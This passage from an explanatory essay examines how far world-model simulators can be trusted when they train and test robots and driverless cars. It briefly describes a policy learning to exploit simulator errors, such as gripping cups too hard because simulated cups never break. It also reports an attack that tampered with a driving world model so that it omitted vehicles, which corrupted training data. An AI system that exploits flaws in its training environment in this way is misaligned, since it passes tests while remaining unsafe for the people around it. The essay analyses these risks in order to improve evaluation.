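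But these observations come from trials of a robot at a table, with five tasks, eight-second runs and a few kinds of change. People most want a simulator for events that are too rare or dangerous to stage, and they have the fewest real results for those events. A developer can reduce the problem by testing the simulator on slightly unfamiliar scenes to see how quickly its accuracy falls. People must still judge how similar an untested emergency is to the scenes in the trials, and they can't do that well without some idea of how the simulator works.

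Wang and colleagues say that a simulated evaluation has value only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it tests and covers the conditions of real use. Suppose a robot mishandles five in every 100 hazards, and its simulator would hide a mistake on 10 in every 100. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, tests will miss about 0.5 failures per 100 hazards. If both come from the same gap in the training data, such as a lack of glass doors, tests could miss all five.

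It is hard to tell how independent the current simulators are. Genie 3's wide training gives Waymo's simulator knowledge from beyond the company's own roads. But GAIA-2 can use internal representations from a proprietary driving model, so it may be linked to the kind of system it tests. In the robot study, Google made the policies, the simulator and the program that edited the scenes. Real trials can partly make up for this, because their physical outcomes don't depend on who trained the simulator.

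Developers may also miss a policy's faults if they test it in the same world model they used to train it. Training rewards whatever works in the simulated world, including behaviour that exploits its errors. A robot might learn to squeeze cups too hard because simulated cups never break, and it would then pass every simulated test with cups. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can retain such biases after the world model is no longer in use.

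Action sensitivity matters especially here. If a simulator hardly responds to a car's actions, late braking will look about as safe as early braking, and a dangerous driving policy will score nearly as well as a good one. Developers would have to check the simulator's action sensitivity against reality, but Gaggar and colleagues' measure requires exact resets, which are impossible on a real road.

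### Proposals for safety and regulation

Tran argues that the US Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires tests under hostile conditions but doesn't address whether the simulated world used to train a system was trustworthy. Tran cites a study that shows why this matters. Researchers tampered with the inputs of a driving world model and made it leave out vehicles or shift lanes. Their attacks succeeded up to 55% of the time, and the videos still looked normal. When they used the altered videos as training data, planning performance fell by about 20%.

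Tran expects regulators to rely more on monitoring, recalls and legal liability, since some failures may appear only in use. She also mentions constraints built into a system and independent monitors that can intervene while it runs. Such measures suit driverless cars fairly well, because a regulator can restrict where a fleet drives. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did this in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. These measures are less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure could kill many people.

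Other proposals concern what developers should measure. Zeng and Dong want tests in which the car's decisions change what happens next, rather than comparisons with fixed recordings. Wang and colleagues recommend tracing an error from the data to the physical action. In their example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, its world model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves the robot too little time to stop. An accuracy score for the world model alone would not show which of these failures an engineer should fix, or whether a better planner would have avoided the collision despite the wrong prediction.

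### The differences that matter most

Many of a world model's predictions can be checked against what happens soon afterwards, and this is the most important difference from language models. A robot's cameras will show whether a cup moved as predicted, whereas a user may never discover that a chatbot's answer about history was wrong. Companies that keep records of predictions and outcomes can judge unusually well how much to trust a world model on short, routine tasks.

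However, the robot observes only the outcome of the action it takes. If the world model wrongly predicts that a safe route is dangerous, the robot will avoid it and may never collect the evidence that would correct the error. Similarly, no one can see what would have happened if a car had braked half a second later. A world model is useful for planning and testing because it predicts the outcomes of alternative actions, but these predictions are much harder to check than predictions about what happens next.

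World models also shift the decision to trust from users to engineers, companies and regulators. A person who reads a chatbot's answer can usually reject it, ask for a source or look it up. A robot may act on a prediction within a fraction of a second, before anyone could check it, and the pedestrian beside a driverless car never agreed to rely on a simulator. Ordinary people's caution, which offers some protection against bad answers from language models, will therefore help little here. Those who do decide have better tools than the public, but also stronger reasons to accept a cheap simulated test in place of an expensive real one.

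Trust is therefore more likely to match the evidence when developers use world models for short-term control than when they use them to test other systems. If a robot keeps dropping cups, its owner will soon stop trusting it. A simulator that makes a dangerous car look safe could be trusted for years, until the cars encounter the situation it simulated incorrectly.
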